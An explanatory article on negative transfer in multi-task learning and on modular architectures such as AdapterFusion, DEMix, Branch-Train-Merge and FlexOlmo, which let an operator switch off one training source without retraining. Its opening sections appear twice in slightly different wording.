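# Switching off harmful training sources in a frozen multi-task model without retraining

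## How can one training source harm another task, and what does it mean to remove it afterwards?

Multi-task learning trains one machine-learning model on several tasks or datasets together, in the hope that what it learns from one will help with the others. It often does, but a task or dataset can also make the model worse at a task its operator cares about, and the operator may discover this only after training. The obvious remedy is to retrain without it, but this is expensive for a large model. The alternative is to build the model so that what it learns from each task or dataset sits in a separate part, and then to switch off the harmful part while leaving all other weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged.

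A source is a task or dataset used in training that an operator can keep or remove as one unit. The target task is the one whose performance the operator wants to protect or improve. A component is the part of the model that belongs to one source, such as a small module added to the network.

Most multi-task models have two stages. An encoder turns the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called the representation, which all tasks share. Each task then has its own small final layer, called the readout or head, that turns the representation into an answer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write the model for task $k$ as $f_{\theta,\phi_k} = h_{\phi_k} \circ g_\theta$, where the encoder $g$ has weights $\theta$ shared by all tasks and the readout $h$ has weights $\phi_k$ used only for task $k$.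 Training minimizes the sum of the task losses, so every task influences the updates to $\theta$. A part of the model is frozen when no further training updates it, and a representation is frozen when its encoder and components all keep their weights.

### Two ways to measure the harm

Negative transfer occurs when a source lowers performance on a target task compared with training without that source. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to experiments from 2005 and credits the mathematical definition to *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018). "Training without that source" has two common meanings, which differ in what else stays in the training set.

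The first compares training on everything with training on the target alone. If $F$ is the model's error on the target task $t$ and $S$ is the full set of sources, the gap is

$$G = F(S \cup \{t\}) - F(\{t\}),$$

and a positive gap means that the sources, taken together, did harm. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, apply the same comparison to any subset of the sources. The second way leaves out one source $k$ and keeps the rest:

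$$I_k = F(S \cup \{t\}) - F(S \setminus \{k\} \cup \{t\}).$$

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) treats this leave-one-out score as the ground truth for a single task's influence. Computing it for all $K$ tasks takes $K+1$ full training runs.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model trained on the target alone makes 20 percent errors, one that adds source B makes 12 percent, and one that adds both A and B makes 15 percent. Then $G = -5$ points and multi-task training looks successful, but $I_A = +3$, so the model would make fewer errors without A. Now suppose A and B are near copies of each other and equally harmful, so that the error rate is 10 percent for the target alone and 14 percent with either source or both. Then $G = +4$, but both leave-one-out scores are zero, because removing one copy leaves the other in place.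 The effects of sources do not add up, which is why Zhang, Duan and Zhang fit models with interactions between tasks. Someone deciding what to switch off usually wants the leave-one-out score, since the other sources will stay, but in the second example that score would lead them to leave both harmful sources on.

It is normal for some training sources to help a target task and others to harm it. Li and colleagues paired target tasks from a 51-task classification dataset with each of the other 50 tasks in turn, and all four targets they plot had some partners that helped and some that hurt. Harm still occurs in current language models. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) found that replacing an average source with methodological critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points.

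Whether one training source harms another task can depend on the baseline. *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gathered 107 language tasks and fine-tuned a pretrained model on pairs of task families, such as summarization with question answering. Of 56 cross-family results, 21 were worse than training within the family on the same amount of the family's own data, and 38 were worse than within-family training with the same total compute. For example, closed-book question answering, where the model must answer from memory, scored 14.68 on its own at equal data and 19.98 at equal compute. It scored 16.48 when trained with commonsense reasoning, which is better than the equal-data baseline but worse than the equal-compute one. When trained with summarization, it scored 7.84, which is worse than both baselines.

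Aribandi and colleagues then used these results to pick tasks for pretraining, the long training phase before any fine-tuning. They kept the four most helpful families, 48 tasks in all, then fine-tuned the resulting model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and scored it there. It reached 76.4, compared with 76.1 with no added tasks, 77.0 on average for 55 tasks picked at random and 79.9 for all 107. They concluded that negative transfer in fine-tuning "does not necessarily inhibit pre-training". I think this result is narrower than it sounds, because the full collection included SuperGLUE's own tasks and the final fine-tuning could have undone earlier damage. It is still a reason not to reuse a list of harmful sources from one training phase in another.

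## How can one training source harm another task, and what does it mean to remove it afterwards?

Multi-task learning trains one machine-learning model on several tasks or datasets together, in the hope that what it learns from one will help with the others. It often does, but some of the added data can make the model worse at a task its operator cares about, and the operator may discover this only after training. The obvious remedy is to retrain without that data, but this is expensive for a large model. The alternative is to build the model so that what it learns from each task or dataset is stored in a separate part. The operator can then switch off the harmful part and leave all the other weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged.

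A source is a task or dataset used in training that an operator can keep or remove as one unit. The target task is the one whose performance the operator wants to protect or improve. A component is the part of the model that belongs to one source, such as a small module added to the network.

Most multi-task models have two stages. An encoder turns the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called the representation, which all tasks share. A small final layer for each task, called the readout or head, then turns the representation into an answer. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write the model for task $k$ as $f_{\theta,\phi_k} = h_{\phi_k} \circ g_\theta$, where the encoder $g$ has weights $\theta$ shared by all tasks and the readout $h$ has weights $\phi_k$ specific to task $k$. Training minimizes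 the sum of the task losses, so every task affects the updates to $\theta$. A part of the model is frozen when training no longer updates it, and a frozen representation is one whose encoder and components all keep their weights.

### Two ways to measure the harm

Negative transfer occurs when a source lowers performance on a target task compared with training without that source. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2020) traces the idea to experiments from 2005 and credits the mathematical definition to *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai et al., 2018). The meaning of "training without that source" depends on what else stays in the training set, and two choices are common.

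One way is to compare training on everything with training on the target alone. If $F$ is the model's error on the target task $t$ and $S$ is the full set of sources, the gap is

$$G = F(S \cup \{t\}) - F(\{t\}),$$

and a positive gap means that the sources, taken together, did harm. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, apply the same comparison to any subset of the sources. The other way is to leave out one source $k$ and keep the rest:

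$$I_k = F(S \cup \{t\}) - F((S \setminus \{k\}) \cup \{t\}).$$

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) treats this leave-one-out score as the ground truth for a single task's influence. Computing it for all $K$ tasks takes $K+1$ full training runs.

$G$ and the leave-one-out score $I_A$ can disagree. Suppose a model trained on the target alone makes 20 percent errors, one that adds source B makes 12 percent, and one that adds both A and B makes 15 percent. Then $G = -5$ points and multi-task training looks like a success, yet $I_A = +3$, so the model would make fewer errors without A. Or suppose A and B are near copies of each other and equally harmful, so that the model makes 10 percent errors with the target alone and 14 percent with either source or both. Now $G = +4$, but both leave-one-out scores are zero, because removing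 one copy leaves the other in place. Someone deciding what to switch off usually wants the leave-one-out score, since the other sources will stay, but in this second case it would lead them to switch off neither source.

A task is usually helped by some training sources and harmed by others. Li and colleagues paired target tasks from a 51-task classification dataset with each of the other 50 tasks in turn, and all four targets they plot have some partners that help and some that hurt. Harm also occurs in current language models. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) found that replacing an average source with methodological critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points.

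Whether one training source harms another task can depend on the baseline. *ExT5* (Aribandi, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gathered 107 language tasks and fine-tuned a pretrained model on pairs of task families, such as summarization with question answering. In 21 of 56 cross-family results, a family scored worse than when trained alone on the same amount of its own data. In 38, it scored worse than when trained alone with the same total compute. Closed-book question answering, where the model must answer from memory, scored 14.68 alone at equal data and 19.98 alone at equal compute. Training it with commonsense reasoning gave 16.48, which is better than the first baseline but worse than the second. Training it with summarization gave 7.84, which is worse than both.

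Aribandi and colleagues then tried to use these results to pick tasks for pretraining, the long phase before fine-tuning. They pretrained a model on the four most promising families, 48 tasks in all, then fine-tuned and scored it on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It scored 76.4, compared with 76.1 with no added tasks, an average of 77.0 with 55 tasks picked at random, and 79.9 with all 107. They concluded that negative transfer in fine-tuning does not necessarily carry over to pretraining. The evidence is limited because the full collection included SuperGLUE's own tasks and the final fine-tuning may have undone earlier damage. Still, it is a reason not to assume that sources found harmful in one training phase will be harmful in another.

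Languages can also interfere with each other during pretraining. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) scored pairs of languages by how much text a bilingual model needs to match a monolingual one. A score of zero means that the second language neither helps nor hurts, and a negative score means that it hurts. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others. These scores concern loss on the target language during pretraining, before any fine-tuning, so they do not contradict the ExT5 result.

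### Why it happens

The explanation that researchers reach for most often is gradient conflict. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise its loss fastest, and training steps the other way. For two tasks with gradients $g_k$ and $g_l$ on the shared weights, the cosine

$$c_{kl} = \frac{\langle g_k, g_l \rangle}{\|g_k\|\,\|g_l\|}$$

is negative when a step that helps one task sets the other back. Gradients can also differ greatly in size, and then the larger one dominates the shared update.

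Conflict of this kind is real, but it is a poor guide to which source does harm, so a negative cosine is weak grounds for switching a source off. Mueller and colleagues split a set of clothing images in two and trained on both halves together. Accuracy on the first half rose, but it fell when they shuffled the second half's labels. In both cases the gap in test accuracy opened early, while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, so incomplete optimization cannot explain it. They then trained three small image tasks with different companions. More conflict went with worse optimization but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For one task, recognizing fish, the companions that conflicted most gave the best result.

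Limited capacity is a second cause, and Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives it an exact form. Let $Z$ be the shared representation, let $C$ be the most information it can carry about the input, and let $Y_1, \ldots, Y_T$ be the correct answers to $T$ tasks. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z; Y_t) \le C + TC(Y_1, \ldots, Y_T),$$

where $I(Z;Y_t)$ is the information that the representation holds about task $t$, and the total correlation $TC$ measures how far the tasks' answers overlap. Take four unrelated yes-or-no tasks that need one bit each, and a representation that carries three bits. At least one task must go short. If two of the tasks always have the same answer, the overlap is one bit and the bound no longer forces a loss. So adding sources to a fixed representation must eventually cost some task something, unless the new sources largely repeat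 the old ones.

Khan also works out that giving groups of tasks their own capacity helps exactly when the drop in interference exceeds the loss of information that the groups could have shared. He tested this with LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen network that add a low-rank matrix to existing weights. On twelve emotion labels with a total rank of 8, one shared adapter scored 0.708 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), while adapters for groups of similar tasks scored 0.821. On eight language tasks that were more varied, group adapters scored 0.723, only slightly above the 0.720 for one adapter per task and 0.712 for a shared adapter.

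Capacity alone cannot explain the emotion test results, though. The shared adapter scored 0.744 at rank 4 but 0.682 at rank 32, and extra capacity should not have lowered the score. The wide error bars at the higher ranks suggest that unstable training contributed.

Two other results fit the capacity account better. Longpre and colleagues found that adding languages raises the loss on each one, and that the penalty shrinks as models grow. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained tiny networks on pairs of tasks drawn from a set of four. They computed a statistic, borrowed from quantum physics, that cannot exceed 2 if each task's right and wrong answers don't depend on which task it was trained with. The statistic averaged 2.31 with three hidden units and had fallen to 2.00 by six. The excess over 2 shows that training partners changed what a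 task learned when capacity was limited. The fall to 2.00 is less informative, because the statistic necessarily equals 2 once all four tasks are learned perfectly.

Even when a model has enough capacity for all its tasks, a feature that one task needs may also harm another. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a model that learns to spot cows and to classify scenery. The scenery task adds pasture to the shared representation, and because most cows in the training photographs stand in pastures, the cow readout comes to rely on grass. In a synthetic test with known causes, training on several tasks instead of one left training accuracy about the same (0.936 against 0.931) but lowered validation accuracy from 0.906 to 0.882. The share of the model's sensitivity that went to irrelevant features rose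 from 0.128 to 0.246. Since the model fit the training data just as well, neither conflict between tasks nor lack of capacity explains the drop. Switching off a source is most promising in this case, because the damage comes from something that the source added.

The last cause is where the model stores what it learns from a source, which may do harm even when the information is correct. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small models on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle that three of them form. He then added 100 invented cities by fine-tuning on each possible pair of tasks. All the data came from one consistent map, so he expected each pair to do about as well as the better of its two tasks. Pairs that included the distance task did worse than that. When Park decoded the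 new cities' coordinates from these models' representations, the errors were nearly ten times as large as with other pairs. He calls distance a divergent task because a model trained on it alone forms a different representation from models trained on the other tasks. He suggests that its gradients store new cities in "hidden spaces" that the other tasks do not use, though the evidence is correlational and the models are small.

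### Switching one contribution off

A small invented example shows what removal does. Let the representation be a base plus one contribution from each of two sources:

$$h = b + m_A a + m_B s.$$

Each switch $m$ is 1 when its source is on and 0 when it is off. The target task is to tell whether a photograph shows a cow. Source A covers animal shapes and source B covers scenery, and $h$ holds two numbers, one for shape and one for setting. For a cow on a beach, $b = (0.2, 0)$, $a = (1.0, 0)$ and $s = (0, -2.0)$, where the setting value in $s$ is negative because a beach doesn't look like a pasture. A fixed readout adds the two numbers in $h$ and outputs "cow" if the sum is above zero. With both sources on, the sum is −0.8 and the output is wrong. Switching scenery off raises the sum to 1.2 and corrects the output without changing any weights.

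Now suppose the readout was trained with both sources on. Scenery lowered the sum on most of the readout's training photographs, so the readout learned an offset of +1.5 to compensate. A second photograph, of an empty beach, differs from the first only in that $a = (-1.0, 0)$.

| Photograph | Readout | Both sources on | Scenery off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | No offset | −0.8, wrong | 1.2, right |
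| Empty beach | No offset | −2.8, right | −0.8, right |
| Cow on a beach | Offset of +1.5 | 0.7, right | 2.7, right |
| Empty beach | Offset of +1.5 | −1.3, right | 0.7, wrong |

With the offset, the same switch makes the model detect a cow on an empty beach. This is an example of co-adaptation, in which parts that train together come to depend on each other, so removing one disturbs the rest. Components can co-adapt with each other as well as with the readout. If A had learned to overshoot because B always pulled the other way, switching B off would leave the overshoot uncorrected. The leave-one-out score does not capture this effect because it describes a model trained without B, whose other parts never adjusted to it. A model with B switched off may be quite different.

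### What counts as removal

In the strict sense, the operator changes only the switches, while the encoder, the remaining components and the readout stay frozen. A looser version also refits the readout on target data after the switch, which in the example would bring the offset back towards zero. This retrains the readout, but it still falls within the subject as long as no weight of the representation changes. Anyone reporting results from this version should mention the refit, because it needs labeled data and can improve the target task by itself. A fair comparison refits the readout both with the source on and with it off.

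*I-CARE* (2026) defines machine unlearning as modifying a model to remove the influence of a "forget set" while keeping what the model learned from the remaining "retain set". By that definition, switching off a training source is one way to unlearn. Gradient-based unlearning instead trains the model further, for instance with steps that raise the loss on the forget set, and so changes weights that other tasks use. It may also hide a capability without erasing it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one such method cut accuracy on forgotten image classes to between 0 and 2 percent. But in one of the study's tests of unlearned models, a new linear readout on the frozen encoder classified 34 to 78 percent of images from forgotten classes correctly.

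Those figures measure whether a capability has gone, not whether a harmed task recovers, and either can happen without the other. In the last row of the table, for example, removing the scenery contribution completely made the cow detector worse. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) sets a standard for image generators that is stricter than both, requiring the model after removal to match the one that the same procedure would have built without the source.

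Choosing sources before training avoids co-adaptation with a bad source altogether. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) improved results on a variety of target tasks by deleting harmful examples from ImageNet, a large image collection, before pretraining on it. But finding out what to delete can take many training runs, because twenty sources have over a million subsets and each subset tested needs its own run. With switchable components, testing a subset takes only an evaluation on the target task, and the operator can choose different switches for different targets. However, sources in separate components share less, so the model may lose some of the benefit of training on them together.

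## How are models built from separately trained components that can be switched off?

Ordinary training gives an operator nothing to switch off, because every source changes the same weights. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMIX Layers*, call this dense training. If $g_k(\theta)$ is the gradient of source $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size, the weights after $T$ steps are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{k} g_k(\theta_t).$$

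The operator cannot remove one source's influence by subtracting its terms from this sum, because every gradient depends on the current weights $\theta_t$, which all the sources have already shaped. Without source $k$, training would have passed through different weights, and the other sources would have contributed different terms.

Dividing a network into parts is not enough to make a training source removable. A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel sub-networks, called experts, in some of its layers, and a router that decides which experts an input uses and with what weight. Usually the experts and the router train together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to a single source. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested the effect of removing experts from OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model that uses eight experts per layer for each token (a word or piece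 of a word). Removing the seven with the largest weights from one early or middle layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, a small amount. In layer 15, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Switching off an expert in such a model may therefore have almost no effect, and any effect it has will not correspond to removing a source.

For a switch to work, the builder has to decide before training which weights each source may change. The components then need some way of working together. The cow detector simply added the contributions of its two sources, but most real designs use a weighted sum,

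$$y(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, c_i(x),$$

where $c_i(x)$ is the output of component $i$ and $w_i(x)$ is its weight for the input $x$. This raises a question that the cow detector avoided. Suppose three components have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the operator switches off the first. If the others keep their weights, the total falls to 0.5 and later layers receive a weaker signal than they had in training. If the model rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4, the total is 1 again, but each remaining component now counts for twice as much as before.

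### Adapters with a learned combination

Four earlier designs led up to FlexOlmo, a language model from 2025 that takes the idea furthest. The oldest of the four is by Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*. They started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and kept its weights $\Theta_0$ frozen. In the first stage they trained one adapter $\Phi_n$ for each task $n$, using only that task's data $D_n$ and loss $L_n$:

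$$\Phi_n \leftarrow \arg\min_{\Phi} L_n(D_n; \Theta_0, \Phi).$$

Each adapter squeezes a layer's 768 numbers down to 48 and expands them again, which leaves room for only a small correction. In the second stage they froze the adapters too, and trained a fusion layer $\Psi_m$ that combines all $N$ of them for one target task $m$:

$$\Psi_m \leftarrow \arg\min_{\Psi} L_m(D_m; \Theta_0, \Phi_1, \ldots, \Phi_N, \Psi).$$

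The fusion layer is a form of attention. It compares the network's current state $h$ with each adapter's output $z_n$ and turns the resulting scores into weights:

$$s_n = \mathrm{softmax}_n\big((h^\top Q)\cdot(z_n^\top K)\big), \qquad o = \sum_n s_n\, z_n^\top V.$$

The second stage learns the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The softmax function ensures that the weights are all positive and sum to 1.

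The operator switches a source off by leaving its adapter out of the softmax, which raises the other adapters' weights so that they still sum to one. Setting the adapter's output to zero instead would give it a score of zero, which the softmax turns into a positive weight, so the other adapters' weights would sum to less than one. The co-adaptation problem could arise with either method, because the fusion layer and the readout were trained with every adapter present.

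Across 16 language tasks, fusing separately trained adapters gave an average accuracy of 77.3 percent, compared with 76.1 for each task's own adapter and 75.5 for fine-tuning the whole network on each task. Tasks with small datasets improved most. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 71.0 to 76.8 percent. Accuracy improved on ten tasks, stayed within 0.3 points on five and fell on one, Winogrande, from 61.1 to 60.2 percent, although in principle a bad source should do no harm because the fusion layer can learn to ignore an unhelpful adapter. Pfeiffer and colleagues did not switch off sources one at a time to see which was responsible, though they mention evidence that pruning the least active adapters barely reduces performance.

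A fusion layer is large for what it does. With eight sources and RoBERTa, a similar pretrained model, it adds 21 million weights for every target task. Frohmann, Holtermann and colleagues (2023), in *SCALEARN*, replaced it with simple multiplication. If $o_n$ is the output of source $n$'s adapter, their uniform version computes

$$o = \sum_n \omega_n o_n,$$

where each $\omega_n$ is a learned number that does not change with the input. The full version learns a separate factor for each of the 768 positions in the vector, or 74,000 weights per target. The smallest uses one number per source in all layers, so eight sources need only eight numbers. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the smallest version averaged 85.1, against 85.4 for the full version and 85.0 for AdapterFusion. On the harder SuperGLUE the scores were 74.9, 75.6 and 73.6. Deciding how much to use each source, once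 per target, seems to capture most of the benefit on these tasks.

The eight-number version is close to a literal row of switches: setting $\omega_n$ to zero turns source $n$ off. The numbers need not total 1, and nothing rescales the rest. This has a side effect, because each adapter's output includes a copy of the layer's input:

$$o_n = U_n\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D_n x) + x.$$

Here $D_n$ and $U_n$ are the matrices that shrink and expand the vector, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Switching off one source therefore also removes $\omega_n x$ from the sum. With eight equal factors, the sum would lose an eighth of the signal it passes through unchanged, as well as the source's contribution.

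Leaving a source partly on may sometimes work better than switching it fully on or off. Before designing ScaLearn, Frohmann and colleagues scaled single adapters by factors between 0 and 1 and trained a new readout at each setting, keeping everything else frozen. A higher factor usually helped, but an intermediate one worked best for some pairs of source and target.

### One expert or one model per domain

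Adapters suit tasks with labeled examples. For raw text, Gururangan and colleagues built DEMix, in which a source is a domain, meaning all the text from one origin, such as court opinions or product reviews. A transformer, the standard language-model architecture, alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feedforward layers, which process each token by itself. DEMix has one feedforward expert per domain in every layer. During training, each document passes only through the expert for its own domain $d$, so expert $j$ has weight

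$$g_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attention layers and the token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) have no such separation and keep training on all domains.

New text may have no domain label, so at that stage the model mixes its experts according to how well each one has predicted the text so far. If $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, Bayes' rule gives expert $j$ the weight

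$$p(D = j \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_{<t} \mid D = j)\, p(D = j)}{\sum_{j'} p(x_{<t} \mid D = j')\, p(D = j')}.$$

The prior $p(D=j)$ comes from a small sample of similar text. When an operator disables an expert, its term also drops out of the sum in the denominator, so the remaining experts' weights rise and still total 1.

Separation helped small models more than large ones. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. With 125 million parameters per processor, average perplexity over the eight training domains was 17.8 for DEMix and 19.9 for a dense model trained on equal amounts of each domain. With 1.3 billion, the averages were 13.4 and 13.6. When each text went only to its own domain's expert, the largest DEMix model did worse than a dense one on web pages, one of the two news collections and Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that these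 domains lose more when they stop sharing weights because they overlap with others.

They also tested whether disabling an expert gives the same result as never training on its domain. For each of the eight domains, they measured the smallest model's perplexity on that domain with all experts on, and again with that domain's expert off. They then retrained the model from scratch, replacing the domain's data with out-of-copyright books.

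| Test domain | All experts on | Its expert off | Retrained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences (1B) | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles (RealNews) | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
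| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, disabling the expert raised perplexity about 83 percent as much as retraining without that domain's data. In six domains, the model with the expert off still predicted the text better than the retrained model, perhaps because the shared attention layers had kept some of what they learned from it. For web pages and RealNews, it did worse than the retrained model. The shared layers may have come to rely on the missing expert, or the books may have taught the retrained model something useful about ordinary prose. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It also measured only the domain that lost its expert, so it does not show whether any other domain improved.

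A more drastic way to avoid shared layers is to give every source a whole model. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, first trained a seed model on a mixed collection of text. They then made a copy for each domain (the branch step) and trained each copy on its own domain with no further contact between them. To merge, they simply added the finished models to a set. For new text, each model predicts the next token $X_t$, and the set averages these predictions with the same kind of weights as DEMix:

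$$p(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_j p(X_t \mid x_{<t}, D=j)\; p(D=j \mid x_{<t}).$$

Switching a source off means leaving one model out of the average and rescaling the rest. No other model takes its output as input, so the forward passes of the remaining models do not change. However, if the seed model's training text included the unwanted domain, every copy began with some knowledge of it. Removing a domain's model raised perplexity on that domain by an average of 9.4 when the seed had trained on all eight domains, and by 11.8 to 13.6 when the seed had trained on any of four other collections of text. Models added later can also start from an average of earlier ones, in which case they retain something from sources the operator may want to remove.

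The full set predicted text better than DEMix, with an average perplexity of 17.2 against 18.2 at the smallest size and 13.0 against 13.7 at the largest. But running it takes a lot of compute because, in its simplest form, every model has to process every input. Averaging the models' weights into a single model takes less compute to run. At the largest size, the averaged model's perplexity was 13.4, still better than the dense model's 14.2. However, it has no separate components to switch off, so removing a source means averaging the stored models again without it.

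### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, combined the separate training of Branch-Train-Merge with the shared layers of a mixture-of-experts model. They wanted to let organizations contribute data that they cannot share, and to let them withdraw it later. Their main experiment used one public data collection and seven stand-ins for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit.

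The process starts with a public model that has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Each data owner copies this model and adds a second expert to every layer, beside the original feedforward network, which serves as the public expert. Both experts start with the same weights. The owner then trains only the second expert, on 50 billion tokens of private data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay frozen. Because all owners train against the same frozen model, their experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with each other. In a version with four sources, removing this coordinated training lowered the average benchmark score from 46.7 to 38.8, compared with 36.9 for the public model.

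The router also has to come from separate pieces, since no one can train it on all the private data at once. It is a matrix with one row per expert, and an expert's score for an input $x$ is the product of its row with $x$. Each owner makes the row for expert $i$ by running a sample $S_i$ of 1,000 documents through an existing embedding model $E$, which turns a document into a vector, and averaging the results:

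$$r_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|} \sum_{d \in S_i} E(d).$$

The owner then adjusts this row while training the expert, with the public expert's row $r_{\text{pub}}$ frozen. During this training the new expert competes only with the public one, so its row might also score highly on text that suits some other owner's expert. To make it more selective, Shi and colleagues gave each new expert a negative bias $b_i$. It beats the public expert only when

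$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x.$$

To build the final model, the developer puts all the experts side by side and stacks their rows into one router. For each token, each layer uses the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{Top}k(r(x))} \mathrm{softmax}(r(x))_i\; M_i(x),$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$ and $r(x)$ is the list of scores. No joint training is necessary. As an option, the developer can tune the router on public documents that resemble the private data.

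Opting out at inference, when the trained model is in use, means deleting the owner's expert and its row. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the scores for one token are 2.0 for the public expert, 1.5 for news, 1.0 for mathematics and 0.5 for code. If the softmax covers only the two selected experts, the public expert gets a weight of 0.62 and news gets 0.38. When news is deleted, mathematics replaces it in the layer's output, and the weights become 0.73 for the public expert and 0.27 for mathematics. The layer's output stays the same for a token that would not have used the news expert.

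Shi and colleagues tested opting out by removing the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed. The full model had scored 80.7 on news writing and the public model alone 76.0, so all seven private sources together had added 4.7 points. The result is encouraging for an owner who wants to withdraw without damaging the rest of the model. But the news source was not known to be harming any task, so the test does not show whether removing a source can repair a harmed task.

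The benchmark results include a harmed task. The table compares the public model, the expert trained on the most relevant source, and the full model before and after optional router tuning.

| Benchmarks | Public model | Matching expert alone | All sources, router not tuned | All sources, router tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (five tests) | 58.8 | – | 53.2 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 48.5 |
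| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 18.6 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 78.2 | 80.7 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 42.4 | – | 51.3 | 52.4 |

Without router tuning, adding the seven private sources lowered question answering by 5.6 points. The earlier version with only mathematics, code and educational text had scored 58.6 on these tests, almost the same as the public model. This suggests that one or more of the four sources added later caused the drop, although the smaller experiment used fewer test questions. Switching those four off one at a time would have been an obvious way to find out which. Tuning the router reversed the drop but lowered the scores for mathematics and code.

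Router tuning also complicates a later opt-out. It adjusts all the router's rows together, so after an expert is deleted, the remaining rows are still adapted to it. Skipping router tuning would separate the sources more cleanly but lower performance by 1.1 points on average.

Keeping the sources separate can also lower accuracy. With four sources, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice as much training computation. When Shi and colleagues equalized computation by halving the ordinary model's data, it scored 46.3. So an organization that is free to pool its data and has enough computation to train for longer would get a better model by doing so, but couldn't switch off individual sources.

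Running the model also takes a lot of computation. The full version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token because it uses four of its eight experts. The public model has 7 billion in total. Using more than four experts did not improve results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In a separate experiment, the team added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model. With all three experts active, the combined model needed 2.5 times as much computation per input as OLMo 2, a dense model with the same starting point and training budget. The combined model averaged 52.8 on the benchmarks, against 49.8 for OLMo 2.

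An owner who contributes an expert keeps the training data private but shares the expert's weights, which may reveal some of the text. To measure this risk, Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and generated ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert and 1.6 percent for a model trained on the mathematics data alone. The rate was 0.1 percent for a public model that had not been trained on the data, because some texts are easy to guess. The method can detect heavy memorization, since the rate was 60 percent for a model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset.

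In its announcement, *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit behind the project, describes the 0.7 percent as the result of attacking an expert module, though the figure is for the combined model. The 1.6 percent matters more to an owner deciding whether to contribute, because other people may be able to study the expert by itself. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights. Ai2 also promises that owners can deactivate their data at any time. Deleting the expert does that for one running copy of the model, but not for weights that someone else has already downloaded.

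### The designs side by side

The last column follows from each design's formula.

| Design | What the sources share | What belongs to one source | Forward pass with that part off | Are the remaining weights rescaled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdapterFusion (2020) | Frozen pretrained network; a fusion layer and readout for each target | An adapter | The fusion layer combines the other adapters | Yes, by the softmax |
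| DEMix (2021) | Attention layers and embeddings, trained on all sources | A feedforward expert in every layer | The other experts process the text | Yes, by Bayes' rule |
| Branch-Train-Merge (2022) | Only the seed model's starting weights | A complete language model | The other models run unchanged | Yes, by Bayes' rule |
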